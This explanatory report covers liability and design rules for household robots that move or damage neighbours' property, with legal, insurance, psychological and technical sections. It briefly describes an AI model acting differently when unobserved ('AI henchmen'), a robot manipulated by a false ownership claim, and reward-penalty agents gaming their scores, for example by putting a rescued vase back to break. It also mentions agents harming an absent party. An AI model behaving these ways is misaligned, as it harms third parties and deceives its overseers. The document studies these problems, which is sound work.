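The directive treats software as a product. One of its recitals calls for treating the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can also be liable without fault, though not for money that the agent loses. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) adds that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it still controls the software.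 This matters for a robot that starts moving bicycles only after an update.

Januschewsky reports that the new directive also removes the minimum for property damage claims. Under the old directive, nobody could recover for damage worth less than €500, which ruled out claims for the neighbour's lock and most things in a home.

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* describes the property covered by the Commission's original proposal, and the final text keeps the main exclusions. Compensation covers harm to any property except the defective product itself, certain products damaged by their own components, and things used exclusively for professional purposes. A bicycle that a neighbour rides both to work and for leisure is covered, but a courier's cargo bike used only for deliveries is not. Compensation can also cover lost data, so if a robot puts a guest's phone through the dishwasher,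 the guest can claim for the phone and for the cost of recovering her photographs.

The directive is a poor fit for much of what this kind of robot does on purpose. In variant B, the robot carries the bicycle to the basement undamaged, so the neighbour's taxi fare does not result from damage to property. If a thief takes the bicycle from the basement, it is doubtful that the theft counts as damage either. In variant D, the robot may not be defective. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a robot that cuts a lock to reach a dying person may be working as it should. The neighbour would then have to rely on the separate duty to compensate after a justified act.

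Member states also have to put the directive into national law. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament when Januschewsky wrote on 4 December 2026. If a state is late, the neighbour cannot sue the maker on the directive alone, because directives do not by themselves impose duties on private companies.

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still excludes property claims of £275 or less. A neighbour in Leeds could not use that Act to recover the price of her lock.

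### The European rules on fault, and an American project

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The argument resumed in October 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about bringing liability rules back. A Green MEP compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative. But product liability law already covers an exploding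 charger, because it is a defective product.

The presumption in the 2022 proposal would seldom have helped the bicycle's owner in a claim against a resident who had merely ordered groceries. It would have applied to a private user only in narrow circumstances, such as when the user had materially interfered with how the system operated. The proposal's withdrawal matters more to someone who needs a robot company's records to prove that the company was careless.

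In 2024, the American Law Institute began a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University as its reporter. The Institute's "Principles" are recommendations to US courts and legislatures, so they are not binding unless a court or legislature adopts them.

### When a remote operator was in control

If a 1X employee is steering NEO when it lifts the bicycle, the employee has the intention that the tort requires, and 1X is vicariously liable for that tort.

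Chinese law is similar. In *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026), a Legal Daily report on disputes over rented robots, law professor Zhang Li explains that a company renting out a robot with an operator provides a service as well as a machine. Under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, the company is liable for harm the operator causes at work. It can recover the money from the operator only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence.

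The principal may be liable too. Suppose the resident wrongly tells the remote operator that the neighbour doesn't mind. The operator's honest belief would not protect 1X, just as believing the hoaxer did not protect the towing company in New Zealand. The neighbour could claim against 1X, and 1X would have good reason to seek the money from the resident.

Liability is harder to assign when a human and a robot share control. 1X says its experts "remotely supervise" the robot, which could mean steering it or only watching. Someone who watches the robot pick up bolt cutters and does nothing has not intentionally touched the lock, but may have been negligent. New Atlas reports that a human takes over Weave's laundry robot, Isaac 0, for five to ten seconds to correct a fold. If the robot has already taken a guest's shirt from a chair by mistake, the human who straightens the collar did not choose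 to take it. A company whose staff share control with a robot needs a log that shows, to the second, who was in control.

### What the makers' terms say

Robot makers use their contracts to limit what they pay. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cap the company's total liability at the deposit, which is $200 for NEO, and exclude consequential losses. A $200 payment would cover the lock but not an $800 bicycle. But the cap concerns the pre-order, and buyers have to accept separate terms of sale when they purchase the robot. The pre-order terms do not mention remote operators.

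Other suppliers go further and make the customer responsible for claims by third parties:

- Menlo Research's *Sale Agreement* (2026) covers Asimov 1, a humanoid that buyers assemble from a kit. The buyer has to reimburse the company for any property damage related to the robot while the buyer owns, controls or supervises it. The buyer must also supervise it directly, use it only indoors and keep an emergency stop within reach.
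- RobotLAB's *Terms and Conditions*, from a supplier of service robots, require the customer to cover third-party claims related to the customer's operations.
- Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) require customers who lease its four-legged robot to insure against damage to property, including other people's.

None of these contracts binds the neighbour, because she never agreed to them. If Asimov 1 wrecks her bicycle because of a design fault, she can still sue Menlo Research. The company could then try to recover her $800 and its legal costs from the buyer. Consumer law in many countries might stop the company from enforcing such a clause against an ordinary householder, but Menlo Research describes Asimov 1 as a research kit, not a consumer product.

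These clauses make the buyer pay, although the buyer knows least about the software. A buyer can keep the robot away from a neighbour's bicycle, but cannot find out how the software determines whether a bicycle is an obstacle. If the buyer pays for every mistake, the maker has less reason to fix the ones that only it can fix.

### Insurance and two settled disputes

Whoever is liable, insurance can pay the neighbour if the policy covers that person and that kind of loss. In November 2026 the insurer Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux introduced what they call Britain's first household policy for humanoid robots. According to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026), it covers theft of the robot, sudden damage to the household's belongings, and the owner's liability if the robot injures someone or damages a third party's property. Household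 robots are not expected in British homes until 2027.

Vedomosti's *В России впервые застраховали ответственность антропоморфных роботов* (2026) reports that Sber's insurance company has insured the owner of Sber's humanoid robots against liability. In April 2026, the Chinese insurer PICC made what Legal Daily calls the country's first payout on a policy for humanoid robots. It paid a rental platform 5,976.87 yuan (roughly $850) after one of the platform's robots fell over in use.

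Liability policies commonly exclude damage that the policyholder intended. If courts start to presume that robots intend what they do, an insurer might argue that this exclusion applies when a robot cuts a lock. The resident could reply that the exclusion concerns the policyholder's intentions, not the robot's. It would be better if policies for household robots stated whether they cover damage a robot causes deliberately.

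The cause of the damage also affects who pays. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), Yoav Levy, who runs the monitoring company Upstream, says that a hacked robot, a robot with faulty software and a misconfigured robot could all do the same damage, but that a different party and a different insurance policy might be responsible in each case. Levy sells the monitoring that would identify the cause, but two disputes that Legal Daily describes support his point.

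In December 2025, a rental company supplied a humanoid robot for a restaurant opening in Hangzhou. A red carpet upset the robot's balance, and it fell and smashed a drinks machine outside. The organiser blamed the way the company had operated the robot. The company replied that it had asked for a level floor. Their contract did not cover the situation, so they settled privately and each bore part of the loss.

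The other dispute was about damage to the robot itself. A customer in Hunan rented a humanoid without an operator in October 2025 and returned it with a stiff arm. The owner kept part of the deposit for repairs. The customer sued, claiming the arm had been stiff on delivery. The owner refunded the money because his evidence was incomplete and proving his case would have taken too much work. A neighbour with a bent spoke would have similar trouble proving when the damage happened if the robot had no picture of the bicycle from before it was moved.

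Neither dispute involved a robot that chose to interfere with someone's property, so they are weak evidence of how courts would treat variants B or C. They suggest that many claims will end in a compromise based on poor evidence. For a loss as small as the price of a lock, going to court would cost more than the claim is worth.

### Why people look to the owner

People tend to hold owners responsible for harm done by their property even when nobody was careless, and this tendency appears in early childhood. In *Children Hold Owners Responsible When Property Causes Harm*, Bowman-Smith, Goulding and Friedman tested 572 children aged three to seven. In one story, the wind blew a girl's wagon into a potted plant. Children aged four to six mostly thought that she should apologise to the plant's owner, and that another girl with a similar wagon should not. But a separate group, asked whether the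 first girl had let it happen, answered no better than chance.

When asked who should fix the damage, only the six-year-olds mostly chose the wagon's owner, and only in a simplified story where the wagon hit the plant directly. Bowman-Smith and colleagues think that people see property as an extension of its owner. Their results support expecting a robot's owner to apologize more strongly than they support making the owner pay.

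Harm can affect who people think owns a thing. In seven preregistered experiments published in 2026, with 2,499 participants, psychologists told stories about an inventor who creates a living being. In one version the creature drowns a dog, and in another it saves a dog from drowning. Participants were more likely to judge that the creature belonged to its inventor when it did harm. But when it did good, they gave the inventor stronger rights over it, such as a share of the profits when a circus displayed it. The psychologists suggest that people sometimes call someone an owner to mark who should answer for the harm.

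The effect did not appear for robots in the supplementary experiments, perhaps because people already see robots as manufactured things that somebody owns. The stories also had no buyer, so they don't show whether people would blame a household robot's maker or the resident who bought it. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick studied a closer case in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*. People blamed the users of autonomous vehicles less than they blamed human drivers who caused the same harm. The less involved the human was, the more blame went to others.

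In *To Inspect and Make Safe*, Faraci and Jaworski (2014) give a moral reason for holding owners responsible that also helps divide responsibility between buyer and maker. They imagine a bomb that anyone could disarm by pressing a button, until somebody surrounds it with a force field that keeps people out but would not contain the blast. If the bomb goes off, whoever put up the field bears some responsibility, even if they did not make the bomb. Ownership works like the force field because it forbids everyone else to inspect a thing and make it safe, so the owner acquires a duty to do so. The duty does not extend to people who are hurt only because they violated the owner's rights, such as a burglar who drops a robot he is stealing on his foot.

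The neighbour may not open the resident's robot, change its settings or switch it off to protect her bicycle, so on this argument the resident has to make sure the robot is safe. But the resident can inspect only part of it. If the maker locks the software and changes it overnight, it shuts out the resident as well as the neighbour. In that case, the resident should be liable for what an owner can check, such as the robot's orders, its settings and where it goes, and the maker should be liable for how the robot decides what it may pick up.

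## Should a robot have the same latitude as a person?

The main test so far has been whether an act would be wrong if the principal had done it by hand, which gives a robot the same latitude as a person. There are good arguments for giving it less latitude, and others for giving it more in some respects.

### The case for a stricter rule

A person who wrongly decides to move a bicycle to the basement moves one bicycle, whereas a mistaken policy in a robot's software affects every home where that software runs. If 10,000 robots each meet one obstructing object a day, and their policy misjudges one object in a hundred, they wrongly move 100 things a day. The same people may also suffer each time. For example, robots that mistake white canes for clutter will put away every blind visitor's cane until somebody corrects the software.

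In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at much greater speed or scale. Meddling with other people's belongings could be one of them. American law can ignore harmless meddling partly because few people bother to do it, whereas a delivery robot might do it on every errand.

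Robots also misread situations that most adults understand without thinking. For example, a visitor knows that an open umbrella in the bath is drying and that a half-finished jigsaw is not rubbish.

If the neighbour catches a man carrying off her bicycle, she can shout at him, and he will probably stop and explain himself. A robot may not understand her, and if she grabs it, she has to struggle with a 30 kg machine that belongs to someone else.

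People also get some of their latitude in emergencies because nobody expects them to drown rather than use a stranger's dock. Ploof had his wife and two children on board, but a robot caught in a storm has no life to lose. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral decisions by AI agents, includes a ranking that puts avoiding harm to people first, followed by harm to animals, the agent itself and other robots. The ranking leaves out property, so it does not settle whether a robot may take a neighbour's tarpaulin to keep itself dry. The robot's owner may have a claim to protect a $20,000 machine, but Christie completely rejects saving one person's property at another's expense.

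### The case for the same law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build AI agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law when doing so is advantageous and they expect to get away with it. A henchman robot would leave a neighbour's bicycle alone while she was watching and carry it to the basement once she had gone to work.

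*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It notes that agency law assumes human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so that principals cannot profit by having someone else do the harm. A removal man who takes the neighbour's bicycle cannot excuse himself by saying that his customer told him to clear the hallway, and a robot doing his job should refuse the same order.

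Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human in their place, whether or not those rules legally bind a machine. One attraction of this approach is legitimacy, because in a democracy legislatures and courts make law in public and can settle disputes about what it means, whereas companies privately decide much of how their AI systems behave. The neighbour has never agreed to a robot maker's policy, but she already has rights under trespass law.

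Using the same standard also protects the principal. Suppose the resident has severe arthritis and cannot shift the bicycle. In California, an able-bodied person could nudge it aside without liability. If the resident's robot may not do the same, the people who most need robots will have less use of the corridor than everybody else. Supporters of a stricter rule have to justify that disadvantage.

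The proposal needs some adapting for household robots. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss agents that work through computers and set robotics aside. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government and are unsure when the law should require such agents elsewhere. But they count basic tort law among the most important laws for an agent to obey, so it is reasonable to extend their argument to trespass.

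It is less clear how strictly a robot should obey the law. In England, deliberately touching someone's umbrella may be a trespass, yet people move each other's umbrellas all the time. A robot that never committed even a technical trespass would in practice have less freedom than a person. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would disrupt a practice that the public and lawmakers tacitly accept. Giving a robot the same latitude as a person therefore means considering what courts and owners tolerate as well as the text of the law.

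When the law is unclear, the robot could act on a prediction of how a court would rule. *Law-Following AI* considers this option and adds that the agent must not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. A household robot would also need a rule against counting on the neighbour failing to notice, or deciding that an $80 lock isn't worth a lawsuit. Without that rule, it could break the law for its owner whenever it expected to get away with it.

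### The case for more room

The law limits when people may move other people's things partly because of what people do afterwards. The porter in *Bushel v. Miller* moved parcels and left them by the door. Some drivers who hit parked cars leave without a note, and someone who breaks a lock may have no money to replace it. A well-equipped robot could photograph the scene, put everything back to within a centimetre, message the owner at once and have an insurer guarantee payment. The same act would then harm the owner less than if a person had done it.

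The earlier calculation put the neighbour's loss from a cut lock at $200, made up of $80 for the lock, $40 for the risk of theft and $80 for her fright and wasted morning. If the robot immediately fits a spare lock, the risk of theft almost disappears. If a prompt message also reduces the fright and inconvenience to $20, the total falls to $100. With the same safety factor of 2.5, the expected benefit then has to exceed $250 instead of $500. The guarantee of payment does not reduce the total further, because it only moves the cost of the lock to somebody else.

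A lower threshold can produce bad results, because saving $300 worth of fish would be enough to justify cutting the lock. The argument for more latitude is stronger in variant A, where the robot moves the bicycle half a metre and puts it back, or when a serious danger already justifies some interference. It also depends on safeguards such as a working camera and insurance, and a robot that lacks one of these should lose any extra latitude that the safeguard justified.

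Guaranteed payment could promptly compensate owners for every broken lock, but it may do little to make robots more careful. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, liability encourages insured companies to be careful only if insurers can price the risks accurately or help reduce them. Insurance seems to have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity.

### Should robots copy human customs?

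Much of a person's everyday latitude comes from custom, so a robot with the same latitude would have to follow social norms as well as law. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue that no human community can exist without norms, so robots entering human societies must conform to them. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, reply that people often follow norms that are unfair or that they privately dislike, and four of the seven troubles they describe bear directly on property.

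The people who choose a robot's norms may mistake their own customs for everyone's. Coggins and Steinert imagine a receptionist robot in western Europe that asks every visitor to uncover their face, because its designers did not consider Muslim women who cover theirs. In a home, a robot might clear away oranges from a family shrine because its designers had only seen fruit left out as food. But the robot can know that the oranges belong to someone without understanding why they are there. Biased customs do the most damage when the robot treats them as permission, so it should look for evidence that the household shares the custom, even if that means leaving some real leftovers on the table.

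Letting users vote on the norms creates a different problem, which Coggins and Steinert call the tyranny of the majority. If 51% of residents vote to let robots move anything in the corridor, the other 49% have to accept it, and they might include a blind resident who relies on things staying where they are. But a vote need only set the default, and any owner could opt out by tagging her belongings. This would respect the wishes of even the unreasonable neighbour whose likely refusal mattered to participants in the Hank studies. The tag should not apply in an emergency or allow anyone to block the fire exit with a wardrobe.

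Norms can also change faster than a robot learns. Coggins and Steinert point out that many Europeans gave up shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 arrived. A robot trained in 2019 to borrow pens from people's desks might have kept passing them round the office in April 2020. Updating quickly is risky too, because the first people to abandon a norm look much like people who are just behaving badly. Kolt and colleagues argue that law has established procedures for changing its rules, so a robot that tracks current law will pick up the changes. They admit, however, that law often lags behind technology. For custom, the robot could drop a permission soon after owners start to object but add one only after many have agreed.

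Arnold and Scheutz reply more broadly that robots should follow the "spirit of norms", meaning the often unstated criteria for applying a norm as circumstances change, including in an emergency. A robot that knew people lent pens freely because lending them was harmless would have had a reason to stop when it no longer seemed harmless. Following the spirit of a norm requires much more understanding than copying what people do.

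Robots can also change the norms they are supposed to follow. Coggins and Steinert cite reports that regular users of voice assistants can become more abrupt with other people. Custom can count as permission to move property, so if robots moved bicycles every day for a year, their makers could argue that the practice had become customary and was therefore permitted.

The standard of reasonable care could change in the same way. The workshop report describes research in which jurors deciding whether someone had been careless gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. If no company's robots asked before moving a bicycle, a jury might think that asking was unnecessary.

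Evidence of custom should exclude the robots' own behaviour and include only what owners accept once they know about it. Robots might still change custom in welcome ways. For example, residents who got used to robots putting things back exactly where they were might start to expect the same of their visitors.

### How reliable would a robot have to be?

People who favour a stricter rule for robots expect them to make more mistakes than people, or worse ones, while those who would give robots more latitude expect fewer mistakes, or at least mistakes that are easier to put right. Evidence could settle much of this disagreement, but only if the comparison between robots and people is fair.

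Some legal scholars think human performance is too low a standard, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. The workshop report quotes a proposal to treat an AI as unreasonable if it causes injury at a higher rate than humans and AIs combined do in the same activity. This test becomes easier to pass as robots take over the work. Suppose people move 1,000 objects and get 1% wrong, while robots move 9,000 and get 3% wrong. Together they make 280 mistakes in 10,000 moves, or 2.8%. A robot model with an error rate of 2.7% would pass, despite making mistakes 2.7 times as often as people. The human rate is therefore a better baseline, even if the final standard is stricter.

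A useful study would compare robots and human helpers in the same buildings and record how serious each mistake was. It would have to tell owners about every move, because otherwise unnoticed mistakes would count as successes. It should also record who bears the losses and how quickly the maker corrects a fault. A low average error rate would not justify giving robots more freedom if most of the mistakes affected blind residents, or if the same fault continued for months.

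### Is an owner wronged if she loses nothing?

Suppose a robot moves a neighbour's bicycle, puts it back exactly as it was and tells her. If owners are wronged only by loss, she has no complaint, and robots that reliably restored things could have more freedom than people. But if the interference itself wrongs her, putting the bicycle back does not undo the wrong. Katz's example of a thin man who naps in someone else's bed without creasing the sheets suggests that owners can be wronged without losing anything.

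A robot that moves someone's bicycle can wrong the owner, unlike wind that blows it over, because a company has decided how the robot should treat such objects and somebody has sent it down the corridor. In one respect, this is worse than a passer-by nudging one bicycle, because the company decides in advance that its machines may handle the belongings of people it has never met. That is much closer to claiming authority over their property. If this argument is right, any extra freedom for robots should come from owners or legislation, and a company cannot grant it to itself by promising to put things back.

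Experiments can show what owners object to, though they cannot prove that an owner has been wronged. Researchers could tell people that either a person or a robot had moved their belongings and restored them perfectly, and vary whether the owner had a chance to refuse. If restoration and prompt notice removed nearly all the complaints, that would favour giving robots more latitude. If people still objected when nobody had asked them, that would suggest they care about having authority over their belongings as well as about loss.

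### What does waiting cost?

A rule that makes robots wait does little harm when the only problem is late groceries. In variant D, however, someone has collapsed beyond the locked bicycle. A robot that never touches strangers' things will leave that person on the floor, and they could die while it waits.

The argument about scale also applies to a ban on touching other people's property, because thousands of robots would repeat the same failure to help. In the earlier calculation, when a person lay unresponsive on the floor, cutting the lock had an expected benefit of $200,000 and cost the neighbour $200. The ban would have to prevent 1,000 pointless lock cuttings to make up for failing to help in one such emergency. It could also harm the owners it was meant to protect. If a guest's coat is sliding onto an electric heater, the guest would presumably rather the robot picked it up.

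These examples are reasons to reject an absolute ban, but not every rule that is stricter for robots than for people. A robot could have less freedom than a person when it is acting for convenience and the same freedom when a life is in danger. The remaining disagreement is about doubtful emergencies and whether the robot must get a human's approval first. Requiring approval adds little delay if a remote operator reliably answers within ten seconds, even at night, but it could be fatal if the usual wait is five minutes or the network fails. Makers could measure the response time by putting a training dummy on the floor and timing how long the operator takes to answer. Ambulance records could show how often locked or obstructed routes delay help.

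A robot designed to follow the law would not necessarily help, because common law courts generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger. The lack of a duty also gives makers a reason to be too cautious. If the robot cuts the lock, the neighbour can claim $80 from somebody, but if it goes home with the groceries, the person on the floor may have no claim against anyone.

Some researchers want AI systems to be able to break rules for good reasons. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) calls for AI teammates that can disobey instructions when necessary, and discusses when this becomes a liability. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes related work on "pro-social rule breaking", an idea from the study of organisations. A robot in variant D may need to disobey an order that it finish the delivery first. But it can cut the lock without breaking property law, which already allows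 this in cases of necessity. The robot's maker only has to avoid replacing that law with a simpler ban.

The public may judge a robot that does nothing more harshly than the courts would. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research in which people blamed AIs more than humans for failing to intervene to save lives. It also warns that people judge other AIs by what one AI does, so a robot that stepped over a dying man could damage trust in robots that would have stopped. People may also come to rely on robots in emergencies. A neighbour who hears a fall and sees a robot heading towards the noise may reasonably assume that it will help, and not go herself.

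## How can the rule be written so that a robot can apply it?

A person told to "leave other people's things alone except in an emergency" knows roughly what to do, but a robot's software needs a way to determine whose things are whose, what leaving them alone involves, and when the exception applies. Researchers have tried logical rules about ownership, penalties for changing the world, penalties in route planning, and principles in ordinary language. They developed the last three mostly for other purposes, and those methods often don't account for the owner.

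### Ownership as a probability

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system for Baxter, a two-armed research robot. The system stores the probability that each person owns each object, general rules that forbid certain actions, and permissions for particular objects. For example, Blake might let the robot handle everything he owns except his favourite pencil.

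One rule, "forbid trash if ownedBy any", means that the robot must not throw away anything that anybody owns. If Alexis is the only person the robot keeps track of, and it is 75% sure a wallet is hers, the rule applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that value is above an obedience threshold, which the user chooses. It would leave the wallet alone at a threshold of 0.6 but throw it away at 0.8.

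The robot estimates these probabilities from an object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1 because two people may own it together.

In one demonstration, a user told the robot Baxter to clear the workspace, then stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot learned that the user owned the object and that it must not throw away that object or anything else the user owned. It kept clearing but left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person.

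Sometimes people object without saying who owns the thing. The system then uses Bayes' rule:

P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot estimates a 0.3 probability that Alexis owns a mug and a 0.4 probability that Blake does, and the only relevant rule protects owned things. If the two probabilities are independent, the probability that someone owns the mug is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. If someone then forbids the robot to throw the mug away, the probability that Alexis owns it rises to 0.3/0.58, or about 0.52, and the probability that Blake does rises to about 0.69. If the mug was red and another rule already protected all red things, the robot would learn nothing about the mug's owner from the objection.

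Tan and colleagues also tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks, 15 of which belonged to one of three people. It had to throw away every block that the rules allowed, but it didn't know the rules at the start and received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The system learned quickly, but in a home, one of those six mistakes could be throwing away someone's wallet.

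Another demonstration shows a more serious weakness. A second user told Baxter to throw away the first user's object, and it refused and apologised. The second user then claimed to be the only owner, and Baxter threw the object away. The hoaxer who had a stranger's car towed in New Zealand used much the same method. A safer system would keep the first claim on record and require better evidence before doing anything irreversible.

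### Is everything allowed that no rule forbids?

Tan and colleagues treat any action that no rule forbids as allowed. A robot that arrived in a home without having been given any rules could throw away anything until somebody objected. In their test, when the robot received no correction, it recorded its own guess as right and learned from it. That was reasonable in a simulation that corrected every mistake, but in a house where everyone is asleep, the robot would learn to take the owners' silence as agreement.

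*Towards S-NAMO* (Renault, Saraydaryan and Simonin, 2019) uses the opposite default for robots that clear obstacles, letting the robot move only the objects on a list and treating everything else as fixed. This protects owners when the rules have gaps, but a robot without "coat" on its list would let a guest's coat slide onto a heater. The default could instead depend on the act, so that a robot may look at an unfamiliar object or go round it, but needs a reason to take it, break it or throw it away.

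People are not very good at listing prohibitions, so their lists are likely to have gaps. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a restaurant. Some participants listed what one is supposed to do there, and others listed what one is not allowed to do. Participants produced fewer prohibitions than prescriptions and agreed less about the prohibitions. Someone describing a corridor would probably never think to write "do not take bicycles to the basement", and under Tan and colleagues' default the robot would then be allowed to take them there.

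Malle and colleagues define a norm by its community, its context, the action, how strongly people demand or forbid that action, and how many people comply. The strength can range from −1 (most firmly forbidden) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (most firmly required). A designer could rate moving a bicycle half a metre near 0 in one building and −0.5 in another, and cutting its lock near −1 in both.

Recent systems for software agents keep explicit rules but check them outside the language model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, a 2025 system that grants each action only the access it needs, and POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A robot could have a similar check between its planner and its gripper, so that it would not use bolt cutters solely because of persuasive but mistaken reasoning.

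### Penalties for side effects

A side effect is a change that the task did not require and that whoever the robot is working for did not ask for. Reinforcement learning trains a robot by giving it a numerical reward. If the robot is rewarded only for delivering groceries, it gains nothing by leaving things in its way undisturbed, and nobody can list every change it should avoid.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a general penalty that needs no such list. At each step the robot receives

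r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the present state of the world and a baseline state, and β sets how heavily to penalise that distance. A robot can avoid breaking a vase by taking slightly longer to walk round it, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is greater than the benefit of the time saved, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

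The choice of baseline can make a robot behave strangely. If the baseline is the world as the robot first found it, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In a simulated sushi restaurant, such a robot takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. In a second simulation, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise break at the end of a belt. After collecting the reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty, because the vase is broken in the baseline.

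Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, a method they call stepwise inaction. The robot is penalised once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. This protects the vase, but a robot that has carried the neighbour's bicycle to the basement receives no further penalty for leaving it there, so the designer has to add a separate duty to put things back.

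The distance d also needs a definition. If it measures only whether the robot can get back to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability solves this by averaging over all possible states:

d = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the robot can reach state s from state x. For example, two vases that can each be intact or broken have four possible states. If travel time doesn't count, the robot can reach all four while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking both leaves one within reach, so d is 0.75.

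Attainable utility, a related measure by Turner and colleagues, uses a set of alternative goals in place of states:

d = average over goals g of |V(baseline, g) − V(now, g)|

V is the most reward the robot could still earn if g were its goal. The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses, so the robot could incur a penalty just for picking up bolt cutters.

Neither measure depends on who owns the vase, because breaking the principal's vase puts the same states out of the robot's reach as breaking a guest's. If the principal wants an old vase smashed for a mosaic, the reward for that task has to exceed the penalty. That reward would also be enough to make the robot smash the guest's vase.

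In variant B, the robot can fetch the bicycle from the basement at any time, so if R ignores travel time, relative reachability gives no penalty for taking it there, even though the neighbour will have no bicycle in the morning. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) justifies such penalties by the other tasks the robot may later have to do in the same place, which do not include the neighbour's ride to work.

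### Counting other people's interests

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, point out that these penalties count only the robot's own future abilities. They add other people's prospects to the reward. In simplified form, the robot tries to maximise

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the reward others can expect afterwards

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight an agent gives to its own outcome and to the other agent's. In one simulation, two agents both need the only key to a factory. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 0, the first agent keeps the key. Returning it would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and spare the second agent a loss of 90, so with α₁ still at 1, the first agent returns the key if α₂ is above 1/90.

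Each person can also have a separate coefficient. In another example, the shortest way to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through. The robot crosses the garden if the owner's coefficient is 0 and goes round if it is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the robot gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too.

This approach lets a robot treat a neighbour's vase differently from the principal's, but someone has to choose the coefficients, and a principal could set the neighbour's to zero. Adding up rewards also allows enough residents waiting for groceries to outweigh the neighbour, which her right to exclusive possession is supposed to prevent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on different scales, but do not say how a robot would get realistic estimates of those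 rewards. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes projecting the robot's own rewards onto others. That works poorly for bicycles, because a robot does not need one to get to work.

Later work has developed both ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a stepwise penalty with imagining other people's points of view. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight in attainable utility with one that adjusts while the system runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often the system will violate its limits. These guarantees help the neighbour only if the designer includes her losses in what the system scores.

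*RLVP* (2026) rewards the result and penalises specific violations, such as acting before checking a precondition. This brought violations close to zero in system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rule "check who owns it before you lift it" has the same form. However, a program can verify that a robot checked more easily than that it identified the owner correctly.

Penalties can also make a robot less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested software agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent team, much as a robot might help its principal at the neighbour's expense. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the harmful share of risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). Feedback about the later effects of their actions seemed to help them keep granting favours in safer ways. For a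 household robot, such feedback might be a message from the neighbour that she missed her train.

### The cost of moving an obstacle

The bicycle in the corridor is an example of a standard robotics problem called navigation among movable obstacles, which Stilman and Kuffner formulated in 2005. The robot has to reach a goal and may move things out of its way, usually while minimising distance, time or energy. "Movable" normally means that the robot can physically move the object.

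Renault and colleagues reviewed this research in 2019 and found no work that directly addressed social constraints. Besides the list of movable objects, they introduced "taboo" zones where the robot may not leave anything, such as doorways and a precious carpet. In their simulation, a standard planner pushed a box out of one doorway and into the one opposite, which cut the robot off from its next goal. With taboo zones, the robot reached both goals.

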